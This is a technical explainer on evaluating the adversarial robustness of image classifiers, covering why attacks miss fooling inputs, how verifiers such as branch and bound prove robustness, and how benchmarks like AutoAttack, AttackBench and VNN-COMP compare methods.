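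Cinà and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation's size and found that FMN still failed on 1.3% of CIFAR-10 images in ℓ0 and 0.5% in ℓ2, so it missed solutions that existed. DDN failed on none in ℓ2. In DDN's original test, it failed on 0.4% of ImageNet images with 100 iterations and on none with 300.

If DDN starts with a budget of 1 and never succeeds, 83 increases of 5% take the budget past 55.4, the greatest possible ℓ2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images. The budget then allows every valid image, so increasing it further cannot help.

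## Telling a missing solution from a failed search

When an attack fails, either no fooling input exists within the budget or the search missed one. No number of failed runs can prove that none exists, but a single fooling input within the budget proves that one does, because anyone can measure the size of its perturbation and run the classifier on it.

The smallest fooling perturbation found gives only an upper bound on d*, and d* can be much smaller. On a robustly trained digit classifier, the Carlini–Wagner attack found ℓ2 perturbations with a median size of 3.24. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) brought the median down to 1.15. At a budget of 2, the Carlini–Wagner attack would have failed on at least half of the images, even though the 2019 attack would have fooled the classifier on at least half.

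A lower bound on d* requires a proof, which a verifier can provide. Suppose a verifier proves that no perturbation of size 0.3 or less fools the classifier, and an attack succeeds with one of size 0.4. Then a budget of 0.25 has no solution, a budget of 0.45 has one, and a budget of 0.35 may or may not have one. Proofs take a lot of computation, so it makes sense to check the attack first.

### A search that never moves

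A network with two hidden ReLUs is small enough to attack and verify by hand. Let δ again be the movement in one direction, with negative values for the opposite direction, and let

a = max(0, δ), b = max(0, δ − 0.1), m(δ) = 0.6 + 4a − 8b

The margin is 0.6 for every negative δ. For positive δ, it rises to 1 at δ = 0.1, then falls to zero at δ = 0.35, so d* is 0.35.

Projected gradient descent that starts at zero stays there, because software normally takes the slope of a ReLU at its kink to be zero. The attack returns δ = 0 with a margin of 0.6 both at a budget of 0.3, where no fooling input exists, and at a budget of 0.4, where one does. A start at 0.05 doesn't help, since the slope leads back to zero. Only a start above 0.1 leads towards the boundary.

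### Raising the budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends running the attack with no limit on the perturbation size. An untargeted attack on images should then always succeed, because the allowed inputs include real images of other classes. The attack that starts from zero immediately fails this test on the two-unit network.

Some finite budgets also guarantee that solutions exist for most images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier assigns that grey image to a single class, so if ten classes are equally common, at least 90% of the images have a fooling input. A robust accuracy of 30% at this budget would therefore prove that the attack had missed solutions, even if no one had run a stronger attack.

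Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, made the test without a budget one of six automatic warning signs. They applied it to six published robust classifiers, using two versions of Auto-PGD and ten images per model. The attacks failed on two to ten of the ten images, even though a solution certainly existed for each. This shows that the search can get stuck, but not how often it would at the usual budget of 8/255, because a loss that goes flat far from the original image may still guide an attack well close to it.

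Raising the budget in steps gives another check. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 6/255, so an attack that succeeds on an image at 4/255 but fails at 6/255 has missed a solution. The overall success rate can hide these failures. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 images at 4/255 and on 45 at 6/255, but five of the original 40 are not among the 45. The success rate rises, but at least 50 images have a fooling input at 6/255, so the attack missed at least five.

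Minimal distances can also be compared across norms. The ℓ8 size of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ2 size, which never exceeds its ℓ1.5 size, so the minimal distances must follow the same order. Liang and colleagues found this order in their estimates for 60 CIFAR-10 images, then ran a fixed-budget attack at 0.8 and 1.2 times each estimated distance.

In the ℓ1.5 norm, the attack at 1.2 times the estimated distance failed on 13% of the images, although the earlier run had already found a smaller perturbation that worked. At 0.8 times the estimated distance, it succeeded on one of the 60 images, so the estimate for that image was at least 25% above d*. In the ℓ8 norm, the failure rate at 1.2 times the estimate was only 1%, but the attack at 0.8 times the estimate succeeded on four of the 60 images, so those four estimates were also at least 25% above d*.

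### More steps and more starting points

Some searches fail because they stop too soon. The developers of a defence that combines several networks tested it with only 10 steps of projected gradient descent. When Pintor and colleagues used 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises. With a budget of 8/255, gradient attacks on photographs generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but the paper also mentions a case that took a million.

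The loss can show whether a run was still improving when it ended. For an attack that minimises its loss, Pintor and colleagues track the lowest loss reached so far and flag the run if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total fall. For example, if the lowest loss falls from 5 to 1 over the run, and from 1.06 to 1 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 1.5% of the fall. The run therefore needs more steps or a different step size.

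In the tests of AutoAttack described earlier, Liang and colleagues recorded the step at which each run found its best point. The default limit of 100 steps often stopped both Auto-PGD and FAB too early.

For FAB, a late improvement means a smaller perturbation, so stopping early inflates the estimate of d*. For Auto-PGD, a late improvement may not change whether an image counts as robust, because the attack can keep raising the loss long after it has fooled the classifier. The distribution of best steps therefore shows that optimisation was unfinished, but not how many images Auto-PGD wrongly left as robust.

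PyGRANSO can instead stop a run once it passes the tests for constraint violation and stationarity mentioned earlier. Liang and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.01, and in the runs they plotted, continuing past that point improved the results only marginally.

Passing both tests means the run has reached a valid point where no small step helps. In the two-unit network, δ = 0 is such a point at a budget of 0.4, because the margin is level on one side and rises on the other. The tests can therefore separate an unfinished run from a finished one, but they can't show that a finished run has found the lowest margin. They also take time, and on the fixed-budget problem this method was up to about ten times slower than Auto-PGD.

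Restarting the search from new points can get it out of such a trap. At a budget of 0.4, a random start has a 37.5% chance of landing in the useful region above 0.1, so the chance that ten random starts all miss it is less than 1%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also gives ten as an effective number.

To save time on the fixed-budget problem, Liang and colleagues run ten starts for 20 steps each and continue only the one with the highest loss. One of the discarded starts might have reached a higher loss if continued.

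### Changing the loss and the attack

The choice of loss can also make a search fail. Liang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 90.8% accuracy on unchanged images, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. With the solver PyGRANSO, robust accuracy was 88.7% when the attack maximised the cross-entropy and 68.2% when it used the margin. At least 20% of the images therefore had a fooling input that the cross-entropy search missed. Liang and colleagues think the cross-entropy's gradient grows so large that the solver cannot easily balance it against the constraints.

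An even clearer case comes from their test with a perceptual distance, which compares the internal features that a separate network computes from two images. With the margin as the loss, PyGRANSO found a fooling input within a distance of 0.5 for every image in the validation set of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Every failure by the other attacks at that budget must therefore be a failed search. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded within the budget:

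| Attack | With cross-entropy | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 3.5% | 56.8% |
| PPGD | 25.5% | 38.5% |
| LPA | 80.5% | 97.0% |
| PyGRANSO | 93.6% | 100% |

Fast-LPA, PPGD and LPA are earlier attacks designed for this distance. Running only PPGD with the margin loss would have given a robust accuracy of 61.5%, when the true value was zero.

Running several attacks on each image can reduce the number of missed solutions. On ImageNet-100 with an ℓ2 budget of 4.7, the best single pairing of solver and loss left 42.4% of the images correctly classified. This fell to 40.5% when an image counted as misclassified if either Auto-PGD or PyGRANSO succeeded with either loss. The best single attack had therefore missed a solution for about 2% of the images.

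### Missing and misleading gradients

A gradient attack also fails if the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction. Pintor and colleagues flag an image if its gradient is zero or the software reports an error while computing it. To detect noisy gradients, they draw 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image and flag the image if the loss changes by at least 10% on average. They recommend running both checks on a few images first, because a full attack with useless gradients wastes time.

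The remedy depends on the cause:

- If the softmax probabilities round to zero, the attack should use the scores instead.
- If the classifier is random or its loss is jagged, the attack can average the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image.
- If a processing step such as JPEG compression has no useful derivative, the attack can run that step normally but compute the gradient as though the step left the image unchanged.

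An attack that uses no gradients is an independent check on a gradient attack. It has less information, so it should succeed less often. If it succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, the classifier's gradients are probably masked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests random search on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples each. The search starts far from the original image and, after each success, accepts only smaller perturbations. A failed random search is only weak evidence that no solution exists, since the fooling inputs may fill a tiny part of the space.

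Sometimes the attack finds a fooling input and the software discards it. Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of projected gradient descent in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the run, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. In one evaluation, this affected 23% of the images.

They applied their checks and fixes to seven defences, using 100 images for each:

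| Defence | Main problem with the attack | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients unavailable | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations | Noisy gradients, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Random changes to the input | Noisy gradients | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | Tiny gradients, unfinished runs | 77% | 1% |
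| JPEG compression | Attack aimed at the network without compression | 74% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected inputs | Unfinished runs, trapped in the extra class | 75% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown that the defences had been evaluated incorrectly. The table therefore shows how large the error can be, but not how common it is. None of the warning signs appeared for an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%. Two still appeared for the k-winners-take-all network after the fixes, so even its 9% may be too high.

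Passing every check doesn't prove a classifier is robust. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might still succeed, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says a completely ineffective defence could satisfy its whole checklist.

### Proving that no fooling input exists

A verifier has to show that the margin stays positive for every input within the budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this as finding the lowest margin and checking that it is above zero. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard, so some verifiers compute a lower bound, which takes less computation than the complete search that others perform.

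ReLU networks make a complete search possible because each unit has only two modes. It is off when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged otherwise. A variable s that equals 0 or 1 can record the mode. In the two-unit network with a budget of 0.3, the input to b lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and these constraints describe the unit exactly:

b ≥ 0, b ≥ δ − 0.1, b ≤ 0.2s, b ≤ δ − 0.1 + 0.4(1 − s), s ∈ {0, 1}

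With s = 0, the constraints force b to be zero and δ to be at most 0.1, and with s = 1, they force b to equal δ − 0.1. The same construction works for a, and for every ReLU in a larger network. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints together with on/off variables, can then minimise the margin.

#### Relaxing the on/off variables

The problem becomes much easier if s can take any value between 0 and 1. Adding twice the third constraint to the fourth removes s and leaves

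b ≤ (δ + 0.3)/3

This relaxation includes every real state of the network and some impossible ones. At δ = 0 it allows b = 0.1, although the real unit is off there. The margin in that state is 0.6 − 8 × 0.1 = −0.2, which is the lowest value the relaxation allows. The result is inconclusive, because the negative margin belongs to a state that no input produces.

At a budget of 0.2, the same calculation gives a lowest margin of 0.2. Since the relaxation includes every real state, this positive value proves that no fooling input exists. For budgets above 0.1, the relaxation's lowest margin is 1 − 4ε, so it can prove robustness only up to a budget of 0.25. This gives a lower bound of 0.25 on d*, whose true value is 0.35.

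#### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound continues where the relaxation is inconclusive. It chooses a unit, considers its two modes separately and computes a new bound for each. At a budget of 0.3, splitting on b gives these cases:

- If b is off, the margin is 0.6 + 4a, which is at least 0.6.
- If b is on, then δ lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the margin is 1.4 − 4δ, which is at least 0.2.

These cases cover every input and both have a positive margin, so no perturbation within the budget of 0.3 fools the classifier. With a budget of 0.4, the case with b on reaches a margin of −0.2 at δ = 0.4. The verifier then returns that fooling input, which the gradient attack starting from zero had missed.

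With n undecided units, the search can face up to 2ⁿ cases, though a good bound eliminates many of them at once. A larger budget usually makes the problem harder because more units can be in either mode. In the example, b is off for every allowed perturbation when the budget is below 0.1, so it needs no split.

The verifier in *FocusBranch* (2026) handles changes to a limited number of pixels (an ℓ0 budget). With a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks, it verified 99.8% of the candidate cases when three pixels could change, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five. A larger budget leaves more combinations of pixels to rule out. An image with 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three and 2.4 trillion sets of five.

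#### Measuring how far a relaxed solution is from a real one

The sum-of-infeasibilities method of Wu and colleagues (2022) guides the search by minimising the units' total violation of the ReLU rule in the relaxed solution. It keeps the relaxed constraints and requires a margin of at most zero. For b, the violation is the smaller of b, its distance from being properly off, and b − (δ − 0.1), its distance from being properly on.

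At a budget of 0.3, the smallest total violation is 0.075, with δ = 0, a = 0 and b = 0.075. At a budget of 0.4, the total can reach zero, and any relaxed solution with zero violation is a real fooling input. A search that stops above zero may have reached only a local minimum, so the method runs inside a complete search that splits on another unit and tries again.

### Exact distances and the error of attacks

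A verifier also makes bisection over the budget reliable because, if its code is correct, it reports a budget as infeasible only after proving that no fooling input exists. For the two-unit network, bisection from 0 to 1 finds a fooling input at 0.5, proves that none exists at 0.25, finds one at 0.375, and proves that none exists at 0.3125 or 0.344. After these five queries, d* must lie between 0.344 and 0.375.

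Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this procedure to test the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their digit classifier had only 24 units in each hidden layer. They took ten images and each of the nine wrong classes as a target, and began every bisection at the distance the attack had found. The verifier Reluplex then narrowed the range to 0.001. The table covers only the runs that finished:

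| Training and norm | Finished runs, of 90 | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, verifier | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack came fairly close on average, but six ℓ1 runs are too few to support a conclusion about the ordinary network. The finished runs may also be unusually easy. In the ordinary ℓ∞ case, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the finished runs and 0.063 for all 90. The attack's error on the harder cases is therefore unknown.

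Individual errors could be much larger than the average. Many minimal perturbations were 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. When Carlini and colleagues nudged the starting point towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it. Random nudges did not help significantly, so restarts alone may not be enough. The errors also clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the minimal perturbations were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's.

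An exact distance can also show whether a defence makes a network more robust or only harder to attack. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* compares a network with and without adversarial training in 35 ℓ∞ cases that finished for both versions. Adversarial training raised the mean minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, so it did make the network more robust. But in seven of the 35 cases the distance fell, by an average of 12.8%.

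#### Minimal distances for many images

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) estimated the critical ε, the largest budget at which a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct, for 2,301 combinations of image and network. In theory, this value is indistinguishable from d*. They used 12 networks that classify digits and 200 possible ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, and limited each query to one hour.

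They ran several budgets in parallel, so one answer could make another query unnecessary. The verifier can drop the query at 0.1 if it proves that no fooling input exists at 0.2, and drop the query at 0.2 if it finds a fooling input at 0.1. In a test on the training images, running two queries in parallel reduced the average waiting time per image from 2.7 to 1.9 hours, while total processor time rose from 2.8 to 3.5 hours.

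For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances fitted a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A few images can withstand much larger changes than most, which raises the mean distance above the median. Most of the adversarially trained networks in the study did not fit this pattern, so it can't safely be used to estimate distances that haven't been computed.

A verifier can also minimise the distance directly. MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, does this with a mixed-integer solver. Bosman and colleagues report that Tjeng's team found a significant gap between the exact distance and the certified lower bound in every case it examined. The two-unit network has such a gap, between 0.25 and 0.35. MarabouOpt, which also minimises the distance directly, solves more cases than MIPVerify on some benchmarks. Bosman and colleagues chose bisection instead because it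 works with any verifier.

### Time-outs are a third outcome

A verifier can find a fooling input, prove that none exists, or run out of time or memory. In the last case, it has not determined whether a fooling input exists. If the query at 0.3125 in the earlier bisection had timed out, the known range for d* would have stayed at 0.25 to 0.375, and the search could then have tried other budgets inside that range.

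Bosman and colleagues define the verification gap as the distance between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest one with a fooling input. For their 12 classifiers of digits, unanswered queries widened this gap in only 61 of the 2,301 cases. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

The latest edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives a more recent picture. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe tests of six image classifiers with training designed to make robustness provable. They ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that went on to win, on 10,000 images per network for up to 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. The last column adds the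 time-outs to the proven share to give the range in which the true robust accuracy must lie:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Proven robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
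| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

At a budget of 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has fewer images proven robust than the other network, but it could still be the more robust of the two. Counting time-outs as fooling inputs would rank it lower, and counting them as proofs would rank it higher.

Whether a verifier can settle a task depends on more than the network's size. The competition's main track includes image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The extended track includes one with 138 million, but some of its tasks change only a single pixel. Vision transformers, which have more complicated nonlinear parts, appear there only in versions with about 70,000 parameters and a budget of 1/255. Verifiers don't solve every task in the competition. Complete verification is still infeasible for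 networks with billions of parameters, according to Bosman and colleagues.

### When the verifier itself is wrong

Verifiers can contain errors. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN gave 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers counted one of its results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and an early-stage tool called Agate had 955. The scoring rules discourage guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

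A false proof that no fooling input exists is harder to detect than a false claim to have found one. If two tools disagree, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reports a violation and run the network on it. If every tool misses the same fooling input, nobody notices that a proof is false. One of the competition's benchmarks therefore contains planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent struggles to find, and another uses logic puzzles with known answers.

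Rounding can also make it hard to tell a solution from a near miss. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks with limited precision, so an input very close to the boundary may fool the classifier in one program and not in another. In 2026 the organisers gave full points for a counterexample if its input met its limits exactly and its output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, but they did not treat such a near miss as evidence against another tool's proof.

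A stronger safeguard is a proof that a separate program can check. For linear constraints, such a proof can be a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. Take the case with b on at a budget of 0.3, and suppose that a fooling input exists. It would have to satisfy

0.6 + 4a − 8b ≤ 0, δ − a ≤ 0, b − δ + 0.1 ≤ 0 and δ − 0.3 ≤ 0

Multiplying these by 1, 4, 8 and 4 and adding them cancels all the variables and leaves 0.2 ≤ 0, which is impossible. With b off, multiplying the constraints 0.6 + 4a − 8b ≤ 0, −a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0 by 1, 4 and 8 and adding them gives 0.6 ≤ 0, which is also impossible. The checker only has to repeat this arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover both modes of b, so its result doesn't depend on whether the search that found the multipliers was correct. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require verifiers to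 supply proofs of infeasibility.

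## Choosing a method and reporting the result

Complete verification is infeasible for most large networks, so their robustness figures come from attacks. If the budget is already set, the attack should fool the classifier on as many inputs as possible within it. Otherwise, it should find the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each input, which gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

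| Situation | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One prescribed budget in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | AutoAttack | Its settings are fixed, so results from different papers are comparable |
| The whole curve | Several minimum-norm attacks, keeping the smallest perturbation for each input | Different attacks do best on different inputs |
| The whole curve, with little computing time | σ-zero for ℓ0, PDPGD for ℓ1, DDN for ℓ2, FMN or PDPGD for ℓ∞ | Each needs only one run per input |
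| Another distance, such as a perceptual one | PyGRANSO or ALMA | Neither needs a projection designed for that distance |
| One chosen wrong class | The same attacks, with the target's score in the loss | Reaching any other wrong class doesn't count |
| Scores visible but gradients missing or useless | Square Attack, a form of random search | It uses only the scores |
| Only the predicted class visible | Boundary Attack | It only needs to know whether a point fools the classifier |
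| A network small enough to verify | An attack, then a verifier on the remaining inputs | The attack is faster, but only the verifier can prove that an input is safe |

Targeted and untargeted results should be reported separately, because the same classifier looks more robust under a targeted attack. Targeted runs can still help in an untargeted test, where the target class only guides the search and any misclassification counts as a success.

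### The standard test at one budget

AutoAttack runs four attacks with preset settings. As *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes them, they are:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a rescaled margin, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, also aimed at nine classes
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

The first three use 100 iterations per run. Square Attack is there to catch classifiers whose gradients mislead the others.

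In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Its developers recommend it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses it with one standard budget for ℓ2 and one for ℓ∞.

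### Comparing attacks at equal cost

AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers. It allows each attack 2,000 passes per image. A wrapper around the classifier counts the passes and, once the limit is reached, returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can make no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation, even if the attack returns a larger one.

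The score compares areas under robustness curves. Let ρ be the accuracy on unchanged images and A the area under the attack's curve. A second curve uses the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let A_best be its area and ε₀ the budget at which it reaches zero. Then

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A_best)

With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 1, A_best = 0.3 and A = 0.36, the score is 0.54/0.6, or 90%.

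An attack can score highly despite sizeable errors, because one very resistant image can greatly widen the range of budgets. Suppose the best distances are 0.5 for ten images and 5 for an eleventh. An attack that finds 0.6 for each of the ten and 5 for the last scores 97.8%, although it overestimates ten of the eleven distances by 20%.

σ-zero ranked first for ℓ0 and DDN for ℓ2 in the CIFAR-10 results given earlier, and both also led on ImageNet. For ℓ1, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 98.0% to PDPGD's 97.3% but took about three times as long. For ℓ∞, a targeted version of Auto-PGD led with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Fixed-budget attacks such as Auto-PGD had to split their 2,000 passes among ten budgets, so these scores don't show how they would rank if they used all their passes at one budget.

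The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in the library ART. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the passes before the search reached small budgets. In ℓ2 on ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2%, compared with 95.9% for the version in the library AdvLib. The original used cross-entropy as its loss, while AdvLib used the rescaled margin.

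*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short 2025 paper by Cinà and colleagues, discusses what the benchmark means for people who rely on robustness tests, without reporting new experiments. It names three causes of unreliable results: inconsistent models and measures, library code that nobody has checked against the original, and unequal computing budgets. It also points to the European AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A certificate based on a badly implemented attack could formally meet such a requirement even though the classifier remained easy to fool.

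### Combining attacks within a query limit

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so combining several should give better estimates. Scionis and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on 30 defended classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each classifier and norm. They used 17 classifiers to choose the ensembles and held out the other 13. The ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries are nested, so a user can start with the smallest and extend the same run.

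To compare whole curves, they ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. They then applied AttackBench's area score. They also compared robust accuracy at the usual single budget for each dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. The table gives the number of held-out classifiers, out of 13, on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack:

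| Norm | Whole curve | Standard budget | Mean robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest improvement over AutoAttack was on an ImageNet classifier in ℓ2, where robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack had therefore missed a fooling input for at least 48 of the 1,000 images. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack did better by an average of about two images per classifier.

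The whole-curve comparison may slightly favour the ensembles. Where a robustness curve is convex, a straight line between two of its points lies above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The single-budget comparison is biased against the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues chose them for their performance over the whole curve. But the ensembles had more queries in that comparison. AutoAttack can stop once it has fooled the classifier, so it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image, depending on the classifier and norm. In ℓ2, however, even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers at the standard budget.

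The average scores on the training and held-out classifiers differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks carried over well to new defences. But the reference for these scores is the best perturbation found by any attack in the pool, and all of those attacks could miss the same fooling input. A score of 99.6% therefore doesn't mean that the distances are within 0.4% of d*. Because the pool contains only gradient attacks, Scionis and colleagues warn that it doesn't faithfully test defences that hide their gradients.

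The nested ensembles can save work when someone compares a new defence with an established one. More queries can only lower a curve, so if the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the established one's after 12,000, running the remaining 8,000 can't change the ranking. Scionis and colleagues show this for a pair of CIFAR-10 defences in ℓ∞.

### One budget or the whole curve

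*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of the budget, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used such curves to compare defences. But in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that 12 of the 22 papers they examined from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one budget.

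When robust accuracy is reported at only one budget, the choice of budget can determine which of two classifiers looks more robust. Suppose classifier A has a minimal distance of 0.3 on every input, while classifier B has 0.1 on half of them and 0.6 on the rest. At a budget of 0.2, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At 0.4, A has 0% and B still has 50%. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second.

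They found reversals in practice too. These are the robust accuracies of four small CIFAR-10 networks under projected gradient descent in ℓ∞:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large-margin training with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large-margin training for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

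Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank defences on newer and larger networks at ten budgets, and found similar changes in their order. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places, and in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two. Some of this movement is expected because the ranking at a very small budget mostly reflects accuracy on unchanged images.

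Curves can also show that a defence fits its test too closely. On images of digits and clothing, Risse and colleagues found curves that change slope near the budget used in training. Training may have pushed the decision boundary just past that budget without making the classifier much more robust at larger budgets.

When papers use the same perturbation budget, readers can compare their results without rerunning anything. A single budget can also match a stated threat. For example, if a system rejects every file that differs from a stored copy by more than ε, robustness to larger changes is irrelevant. Testing a weak classifier at one budget also takes little computation, because the attack soon succeeds.

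Liang and colleagues object that the usual budgets have no rigorous justification. RobustBench's stated reason for its budgets is that the true class should stay the same within the allowed range, a reason that would support other values equally well. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each input, which also shows which inputs it handles worst. But estimates of this distance depend on how strong the attack is, as estimates of robust accuracy do.

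A report can give both the curve and its value at the standard budget. For ℓ∞, it is worth also running AutoAttack at that budget and counting an input as fooled if either method succeeds.

Reducing the curve to one number can again hide which defence is better at a particular budget. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under their curves, divided by the area for an ideal defence that matches the most robust classifier on each image. This avoids choosing a budget, but it would rank B above A in the example, because B's average distance is 0.35 and A's is 0.3. A is still the better choice for someone worried about changes of size 0.2.

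A defence's ranking also depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 defence with the largest area in ℓ∞ came 14th of 20 in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Another, trained for ℓ1, came first in ℓ1 and third in both ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th in ℓ∞.

### When the budget changes what a person sees

A robustness curve rests on the assumption that the original class stays correct, which can't be true at every budget. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is within D/2 of both. Whatever class the classifier gives that image, it differs from the class of at least one original, so no classifier can be robust on both at a budget of D/2.

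Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in samples of 10,000. It was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for traffic signs. Perfect robust accuracy becomes impossible at half that distance, which is a budget of about 0.44 for the digits, 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and 9/255 for the traffic signs. These limits come from the closest pair in each sample. A perturbed image can look like another class well before it matches a real image of that class.

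Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 already produce some images that no longer fit their label. Their most robust network classified 73.71% of 10,000 images correctly under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 then classified the perturbed versions of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as still fitting its label if at least two of the four raters chose the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

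Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score about 90% on the full perturbed test set, assuming they would correctly classify every image that the network did.

The evidence is limited, because all three people belonged to the research team and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. The result also may not apply to ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations fooled people more easily when the attacked network was robust.

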